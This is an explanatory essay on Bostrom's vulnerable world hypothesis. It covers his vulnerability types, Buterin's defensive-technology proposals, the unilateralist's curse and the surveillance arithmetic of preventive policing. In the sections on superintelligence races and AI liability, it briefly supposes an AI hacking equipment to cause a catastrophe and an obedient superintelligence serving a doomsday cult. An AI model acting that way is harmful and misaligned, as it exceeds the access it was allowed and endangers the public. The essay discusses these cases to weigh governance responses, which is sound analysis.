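# Whether Strong Global Institutions Could Make Very Dangerous Technologies Survivable

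## What it means for a technology to be survivable only under strong institutions

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that inventors will sooner or later give humanity a capability that wrecks civilization, unless states have by then become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*. The condition about states is important because a technology that would ruin one kind of society might leave another standing, so the danger depends partly on the kind of society that has the technology.

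Civilization has survived since the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945, partly because they are very hard to make.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed and went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, would be enough to make a bomb.

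In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard first tries to keep the idea secret. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the secret himself. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics brings the idea within reach of any inventive science student. So he recruits Albert Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real American government responded by building the bomb. In the scenario, it tries to ban nuclear research outside secure government laboratories, but it cannot explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret.

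Suppose the courts let the ban stand anyway. Universities close their physics departments, leaving many physicists idle and wondering what the secret is. Some of them work it out. A few of those tell friends to show that they know it, or someone who opposes the ban publishes it on principle. Laboratory staff reveal details by accident, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. When many people can each release a secret independently, the chance that at least one of them does so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 500 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that all of them keep quiet is below 1 per cent.

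The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, but nobody can remove metal from an industrial society. Even if the government bans glass and seizes window panes, shards will remain scattered across the landscape for years, and people will hide batteries and magnets before the police arrive. The political will for these measures probably appears only after several cities have been destroyed. Nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what will happen then destroy more. The population abandons the cities and gives up electricity. The state pays informers, raids homes, monitors everyone continuously, and may summarily execute anyone it finds with forbidden materials.

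This is Bostrom's optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to assemble another bomb from scrap. The survivors still remember how to make the bomb, so the danger returns once they relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

The real world could have been like this, because the energy needed for great destruction is not very expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity at five cents per kilowatt hour. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Bombs stay out of private hands because fissile material is scarce, and that scarcity was luck rather than the work of any government.

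### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is in effect that the urn contains at least one black ball.

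His claim has two conditions. He writes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". He gives no date and names no particular technology.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one. It has three features:

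- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a forbidden act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
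- Motives are diverse. Very many people and states act, with the usual human spread of reasons. Plenty of them want money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom calls the world's current condition "semi-anarchic" rather than anarchic. States enforce laws, but even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder still have murders. Society can absorb that failure rate today, but it could not if every murderer were able to level a city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

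Stabilization means changing the default condition enough that a vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. How much has to change depends on the type of vulnerability. Bostrom describes four types, some of which call for better policing, some for better agreements between states, and some for both. A vulnerability can also end without political change if someone develops a cheap defence or society loses the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world will need institutions to protect against it permanently.

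Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

Bostrom deliberately set the 15 per cent threshold far short of human extinction. He wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and a disaster that most people survive could be that bad. He also describes a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future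 potential. Someone can accept the first version without accepting the second. The easy nukes scenario clearly crosses the 15 per cent threshold. Whether it is an existential catastrophe is less clear, since people survive even in the pessimistic ending. That depends on whether their descendants could ever again have glass and electricity without blowing themselves up.

### Where the urn misleads

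The urn illustrates irreversibility well but little else. Bostrom points out that if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise, it would make no sense to slow down dangerous research and speed up protective research, because nobody could tell which was which. He therefore suggests that the balls could have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands could join some of them, so that one invention brings others with it. The urn should also be a long tube, since some inventions have to come before others, and the single careful hand should be a crowd of prospectors competing for gold, glory and citations.

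Nielsen's more basic objection is that a ball's colour depends on the society that draws it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building laws. Whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters. On this view, the same discovery could be black for one society and grey for another that makes it fifty years later. Bostrom's formal definition allows for this because it concerns a set of capabilities under a given social order, although his picture of coloured balls suggests that the danger lies in a single object.

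### Is the hypothesis true?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

People have invented an enormous number of things, and none has destroyed civilization. This suggests that black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, are rare. It is much weaker evidence that there are none, especially if later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones. Some people also argue that if an easy catastrophe were physically possible, chance would have produced it by now. They have used this reasoning to rule out substances like ice-nine, the fictional form of water that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen replies that random natural processes have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements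 of matter, whereas someone who understands the physics can search directly for the dangerous ones.

Nielsen also imagines a planet whose inhabitants could not recognize the danger until they learned chemistry. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so one intense spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen admits that he has not done detailed calculations, and an imaginary planet is no evidence that Earth has a similar hidden danger. The example does show why feeling safe is weak evidence of being safe. Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

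No ordinary test could settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it covers all possible future technologies. Nielsen uses the term "friendly world hypothesis" for the rough opposite, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. It seems sensible to judge how plausible each one is and settle on a probability somewhere in between.

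### Almost certain by default

Bostrom says that if the hypothesis is true, it would be bad news but would not mean that civilization is doomed, because the hypothesis describes what happens without strong institutions. Rabies is a similar case. It kills almost everyone who develops it, but prompt vaccination after a bite almost always prevents it. A doctor can therefore call untreated rabies almost always fatal and still expect a recently bitten patient who is on the way to the clinic to survive.

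In the same way, the hypothesis concerns a default-conditional probability, meaning the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that institutions stay roughly as they are. The overall chance has more parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(default persists) × P(catastrophe if it persists) + P(exit) × P(catastrophe after exit)

Two people can agree completely about a technology and still estimate its overall risk very differently because they disagree about politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both think catastrophe is 95 per cent likely if the default persists and 5 per cent likely if the world leaves it in time. The one who gives the world a 10 per cent chance of leaving in time should put the overall risk at 86 per cent, while the one who gives it an 80 per cent chance should put it at 23 per cent.

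### Three separate questions

"Strong institutions could save us" is really three claims, and a person can believe any one of them while doubting the others.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis does not imply that strong institutions would be enough to make dangerous technologies survivable. It concerns what happens if the world stays in its default condition, and leaves open what happens if the world gets out of it. The word "stabilization" does not settle the question either, since Bostrom defines it by its success. He argues separately that very effective preventive policing and strong global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". In a note, he concedes that either remedy could conceivably make matters worse, for example if leaders with powerful surveillance became more prone to foolish decisions.

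Another claim is that such institutions could exist in a form that people would build and could live under. Bostrom mostly doesn't address this claim. He writes that he will say little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible downsides, because both are already well known. His article therefore gives a reason for stronger institutions, to be weighed against other reasons, but reaches no overall verdict.

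Finally, the institutions must exist in time. Bostrom warns that once a danger becomes plain to everyone, the time left to act could be very short, in a bad case hours or days. In the optimistic version of his own story, the state has informers, raids and continuous monitoring only after the cities have burned. A milder form of those controls might have helped had it been running in 1933, but it is hard to be sure because the weapon's ingredients were so common.

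The distinction affects what to do. Someone who thinks no institution would be good enough has reason to prevent the technology from appearing, while someone who worries only that institutions will arrive too late has reason to start building them early or to slow the technology down.

### An older version of the worry

John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, saw the problem this way before Bostrom did. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in *Fortune* in June 1955, he argued that technological progress was now taking place in a world "both undersized and underorganized". He thought industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology for two centuries by spreading over more territory and forming larger political units, but had no room left to expand now that weapons and machines could affect the whole globe.

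Von Neumann did not believe that banning particular technologies would work. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and that secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. He argued that any authority capable of this would have to be so far-reaching and so perfect that its existence would show that the world's international problems had already been solved.

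This is a serious objection to the idea that strong institutions could exist, but it may rule out more than it should. Bostrom notes that the governance he has in mind must reliably settle only the most serious disputes, and need not make states cooperate on anything else. States might be able to create an authority that could enforce one narrow ban even if they still disagree about everything else.

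Von Neumann put his hopes in a long run of small, correct decisions and in new political forms, which he did not try to describe. Several of his forecasts were wrong, including control of the climate within a few decades and energy that might be as free as air. But his closing question, whether the necessary adjustments can come fast enough, is still relevant. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before, though by his own account it did so while it still had room to expand.

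## Which dangers institutions could contain, and which they could not

An institution can prevent a disaster only if it can influence the people who would cause it. Bostrom sorts his four types of vulnerability by who those people might be: a few fanatics, the governments of two great powers, a billion ordinary consumers, or careful scientists who have made a mistake. Neither preventive policing nor global governance would prevent the scientists' mistake.

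### Type-1: a few people could destroy civilization

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the few people willing to destroy civilization would very probably do so. Nuclear weapons that individuals could easily make would be an extreme example. A harder-to-use technology can also qualify if each use does enough damage.

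Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons by working for a year. Well-funded terrorists would be much more dangerous than they are now, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. He then imagines that the same year's work could instead produce a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release. He calls this "moderately easy bio-doom" and thinks it would probably destroy civilization within a few years. The work is equally hard in both cases, but destroying civilization would take hundreds of successful bombings and only one release of the agent. Some groups have had the motive, since al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

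Punishment does not deter people like this, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom says the chance of catching them depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from activities that nobody wants to ban. A year's work by five people gives the police more time than an afternoon's work by one person, but it may look like ordinary biology. His most intensive form of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags.

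Good policing in most countries would not be enough against bio-doom, because one release anywhere could kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it had an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom therefore thinks some Type-1 vulnerabilities also require global governance, to make reluctant states do their share of the policing.

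### Type-2a: powerful states have reasons to attack

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", an altered version of the Cold War.

By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the rivalry more stable, since neither side could gain by striking first. Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker could not find them all. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if a nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons from further away, and if nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would have survived fairly well, and the other side would have lost everything. A government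 that did not want war might then have attacked because it feared that its rival was about to attack.

The real Cold War may have come closer to this than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that American forces could once identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

Preventive policing does little about this danger, because the people giving the orders also control the police. It could even make things worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Global governance addresses the problem more directly. An effective world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case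 a state cheated.

### Type-2b: many people each do a little damage

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilization. In the hypothetical "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is in reality, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Clean energy is also harder to develop, and nobody can cool the planet artificially.

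Bostrom admits that civilization could probably never have arisen on such a planet, because past levels of carbon dioxide would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. His more realistic variant involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals once common in refrigerators. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and also damage the ozone layer. Industry might have found far more uses for them, and their effect on the climate might have gone unnoticed for decades.

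Even a state that could enforce any environmental law perfectly would have a reason to let other states bear the cost. Global governance is therefore the main remedy. Intensive surveillance is usually unnecessary, because dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. Preventive policing becomes important only if the harmful behaviour is hard to observe or spreads quickly. Bostrom's example is an invention that makes it much easier for criminal organizations to expand.

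### Type-0: everyone makes the same mistake

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that leads its discoverers to devastate civilization by accident. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into hypothetical "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this risk and found it negligible, but their analysis could contain an error.

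Nuclear scientists have made serious errors of this kind. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the scientists were wrong about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere.

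An analysis that finds a very low risk may not be very reassuring, because the analysis itself could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but that one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious error. If the true chance in those cases is one in ten thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten million. That is about a hundred times the physicists' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

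Preventive policing would not help, because nobody is trying to break the law. Global governance would not help directly either, because a world government that trusted the same calculation would approve the same experiment. Bostrom defines a disaster as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even when adequately coordinated, and he does not estimate how much risk would remain after such coordination. Institutions might still reduce that risk by funding independent checks, but this depends on better judgement, which neither more police nor more authority over states would provide.

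| Type | Who causes the devastation | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "moderately easy bio-doom" | A few people who want it | Essential | Also essential if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | States with ordinary motives | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Important only if the damage is hard to observe | Essential |
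| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people who have miscalculated | No direct help | No direct help |

### Two hard cases

Some accidents belong under Type-2a. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and the oceans, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might well have tested their own bomb anyway.

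Bostrom says that this story fits Type-2a because the leaders would take the risk only for fear of a rival. It resembles Type-0 in that nobody wants to destroy the world, but an authority that could make both sides wait would remove the leaders' reason for going ahead. Even a weaker arrangement might have helped. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom suggests that this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb.

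In a note, Bostrom also places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who would take bigger risks. If all the developers would prefer to slow down together, an enforceable agreement could solve this problem.

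However, superintelligence could be dangerous even without a race. If all the developers wrongly believed that a system was safe, they would launch it even if they trusted one another completely, and the resulting disaster would be Type-0. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes what is in effect a Type-1 danger. He argues that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it served a group like Aum Shinrikyo, and that it could speed up the discovery of cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe. An agreement to end the race would give developers more time to find their mistakes, but they could still miss some, and a cult could still obtain a finished system.

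### The argument from elimination

Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and global governance together could give the world general protection. He gets there by ruling out the alternatives:

1. If the hypothesis is true, preventing devastation means restricting technology, changing people's motives, greatly improving preventive policing, or greatly improving global governance.
2. Halting technology altogether is unrealistic and would be a disaster in itself.
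3. Changing motives would give only partial protection.
4. Narrower measures, such as secrecy and deterrence, each fail against some types of vulnerability.
5. Preventive policing alone does not restrain states, and global governance alone does not catch individuals. A general ability to stabilize the world therefore requires both.

Bostrom's argument about halting technology depends on his broad definition of the word, which includes scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies. Under that definition, a complete halt would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. His argument does not rule out banning one dangerous line of research, and he supports some restrictions of that kind. For example, he would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power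 would not make up for bombs being easier to build.

Bostrom's case against changing motives is strongest for Type-1. If one person could destroy the world, reducing the number of people willing to do it from thousands to dozens would achieve nothing. More generally, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. He treats each order of magnitude (one, ten, a hundred or a thousand) as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that there are enough attackers grows with the logarithm of their number. Halving the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 lowers the base-10 logarithm from about 3.9 to about 3.6, so the risk falls by only about 8 per cent.

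Motives matter more when few people have access to the technology. A new biological technique might at first work only in specialized laboratories, and screening their staff could delay misuse by several years. In a Type-2a vulnerability, friendlier relations among just two or three governments could help a great deal. Bostrom observes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

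Type-2b is harder, because so many people would have to change. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt half of them, the change would avert disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent.

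The narrower measures have different weaknesses. Secrecy cannot stop other people from making the same discovery, and scientists have rarely tried hard to keep dangerous results secret. A debate among some of them over whether to publish research on avian flu probably drew more attention to it. Bostrom concedes that successful secrecy might leave no public record, so secrecy may work better than the known failures suggest. Controls on materials work well when the ingredients are scarce, as they are for real nuclear weapons, but not when they are already widely available. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Caution by one laboratory or government achieves little if less careful rivals carry on.

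These points show that no single measure would protect against every possible technology, but a combination of measures might still work against the technologies people actually invent. If the only dangerous inventions ahead need rare materials, for example, controlling those materials could be enough. Policing and governance do not protect against every technology either, since neither stops a Type-0 accident. The argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who expects many different dangers and cannot predict them, while someone who expects one or two particular dangers has more reason to prepare specific defences.

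### Developing the defences first

Bostrom accepts much of this under the name differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can be useful even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order still matters. A vaccine that exists before a pathogen does is much better than one that arrives ten years after it. Delaying the pathogen may also give governments time to become more competent.

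Bostrom uses the principle to advise scientists and funders not to work on biological weapons, or on ways for individuals to alter the climate alone. He urges caution about improving DNA synthesis machines, and suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide synthesis as a service instead of selling the machines. He encourages work on outbreak monitoring, air filtration and the detection of secret weapons programmes. His answer to researchers who say that somebody else will make the discovery anyway is that even a month's delay could be important if the danger lasts until a defence is ready.

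It is less clear who will pay for all this. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or affects everybody. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These were safer for refrigerator owners but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand how. Protection against a civilizational disaster benefits everyone, including people who do not pay for it, so companies will probably produce too little of it. In his earlier notes, Nielsen suggested taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. Governments would have to impose such a tax, but they would need far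 less power than Bostrom's remedies require.

### Could defences replace stronger institutions?

Some people hope that protective technology could make Bostrom's institutions unnecessary. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for building technologies that favour defenders and do not give more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic", and "acc" is short for "acceleration".

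Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus almost at once, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and after two months the disease is gone. Simulations suggest that twenty years earlier it might have been five times worse than Covid.

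The story shows an important advantage of defence, though it is not evidence that these devices would work. Defences need not be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks whenever each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In an invented example, each patient would normally infect six people, and filtered air reduces this to two. If 60 per cent of patients then take precautions and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. The police, by contrast, would have to stop nearly every attacker, since a single release could start an epidemic.

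Defences of this kind also work without anyone knowing who the attacker is, and they protect people from their own governments' mistakes. Buterin rejects the tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, partly because he thinks central authorities are often the source of danger. He says research funded by major governments may have caused Covid, whose origin is still in dispute, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

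Technology can help with other types of vulnerability too. In Bostrom's account of the Cold War, missile submarines made a first strike less tempting, even though there was no world government. Cheap solar power and batteries reduce the incentive to burn fossil fuels. But a measure that protects one side can threaten the other. Bostrom points out that hardened missile silos, like submarines, help a country retaliate, yet enough of them would let it destroy its rival's weapons first.

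Other defences are disruptive or come too late. People could reduce the damage from easy nukes by living further apart, but in Bostrom's scenario abandoning the cities is already part of the disaster. No vaccine or shelter would help against a Type-0 accident that destroys the planet.

### When attack keeps the advantage

Bostrom says that differential technological development cannot by itself solve a long-lasting vulnerability that exists because defence is much harder than attack. He allows that defence might remain much harder even when technology approaches its physical limits. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since there may never be an affordable way to stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage.

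Nielsen calls the worst cases "dominant recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that are extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. A recipe for making a large black hole on Earth would be one, though he considers it implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, because living things have already spread over the planet and transformed its atmosphere. Against such dangers, he thinks the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to them. Enforcing that suppression would again require strong institutions.

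Some advocates of rapid progress argue that people should instead speed up all research, so that defences against each danger arrive sooner. This could help if a defence is possible and the danger is moderate. Suppose an invention brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until somebody develops a defence. If doubling the speed of research cuts the wait for that defence from ten years to five, civilization's chance of surviving until then rises from 35 per cent to 59 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent each year, the same change only raises the odds of survival from about 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent. If no defence is possible, faster research only brings the dangerous invention forward.

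Buterin accepts much of the problem Bostrom describes. He writes that when attackers have the advantage, a decentralized society constantly risks catastrophe, or somebody taking permanent control by offering protection. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom largely about whether engineers can give defenders the advantage, and the answer may differ between pathogens, bombs and AI.

On AI, he says the most compelling objection to his original essay was that there might not be enough time to build good defences. Society might manage it in fifty years, but some people expect superintelligence within about six. For that case, he first proposes legal liability for harm done by AI. Liability would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would encourage them to secure it. He doubts that ordinary regulation would reach the most likely culprits, which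 he thinks are armed forces, because governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

If he were convinced that liability was too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware with chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so the signatories could not favour particular companies or countries. Consumer devices would be exempt. This is a powerful form of global governance, although it applies to only one industry and does not involve watching individuals. It works only if the danger requires specialized hardware from factories that governments can find, so it would not work against easy nukes.

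## How reliable the institutions would have to be

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the police would have to stop nearly every attempt. Simple arithmetic can give a rough idea of how close to perfect they would need to be, but the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

### Eighty attempts a year

Suppose that in a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is willing to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that the real figure is higher. If 1 per cent of those 8,000 people are able to do it and each tries once a year, there are 80 attempts a year. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so missing one does not make the police more likely to miss another. If the police stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, an average of 0.08 succeed each year, or 8 in a century.

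If each successful attempt destroys a city, the world loses about 8 cities in a century. That would be horrific, but civilization would probably survive it. If a single success ends civilization, the same police force would almost certainly fail to prevent that within the century. With A attempts a year, of which the police miss a fraction m, the chance of surviving T years is approximately e^(−A × m × T). Here A × m × T is about 8, so the chance of surviving the century is about 0.03 per cent.

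| Share of attempts stopped | Average successes in a century | Chance of no success in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9987% | 0.105 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

A 90 per cent chance of surviving the century therefore requires the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

Halving the number of attackers does little to help a weak police force. With 99.9 per cent interception, the chance of survival rises from 0.03 per cent to about 2 per cent. With 99.99 per cent interception, it rises from 45 per cent to 67 per cent.

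Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Unlike the first calculation, his estimate does not assume that one success is enough. It uses a "log-uniform" assumption, which treats each order of magnitude for the number of successes needed as equally likely. This gives 10 per cent if there are a thousand attackers and 5 per cent if there are a million. If a particular pathogen were known to need only one release, the first calculation would apply instead.

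### One lax state

If the 80 attempts a year were divided equally among 195 states, each state would face about 41 in a century. If 194 states stopped every attempt and the last stopped 90 per cent, that state would miss about 4. The world's chance of surviving the century would then be about 2 per cent, even though the states together would stop 99.95 per cent of attempts. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the lax state would have to stop about 99.7 per cent of the attempts it faced, even if every other state still stopped them all.

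Attackers can choose where to work, so the attempts would not be spread equally. Bostrom similarly points out that today's controls on dangerous pathogens vary between countries, which lets people look for the loosest rules. If all 80 attackers moved to the lax state, 8 attempts would succeed each year, and civilization would have a 50% chance of lasting about a month.

### Well-meaning people count too

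A well-meaning person could cause the disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action without the others' consent. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the unilateralist's curse is that it will still happen if even one person mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

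If each of N people has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is a good idea. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty.

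In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen have decided against it. In a real case, Thomas Austin brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Fewer people misjudge an obvious danger. If the harm were four times the standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates, only about 3 people in 100,000 would mistake it for a benefit. But if 10,000 people were able to act, there would still be a 27 per cent chance that at least one of them would make that mistake and act.

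Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could discuss the decision with the others, defer to them, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not support the principle. This objection is reasonable for conformity in general but weaker for black-ball technologies, where one bad decision could outweigh all the good ones.

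The curse can also block a remedy. If a treaty requires every signatory to ratify it, one government that wrongly thinks the treaty is harmful can stop it.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon illustrates what policing at this level might involve. Everyone wears a tag, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". When software flags something suspicious, an officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and software monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

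He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a guess at what the system might cost if cameras, storage and computing became cheaper. He thinks the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime and so reducing spending on courts and prisons.

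False alarms may be a bigger problem than money. Real plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly accuse innocent people. If it wrongly accused one person in a million each year, it would accuse 8,000 innocent people alongside the 80 plotters, or 100 for every plotter. If it did so every day, there would be 2.9 million false accusations a year, or about 36,500 for every plotter.

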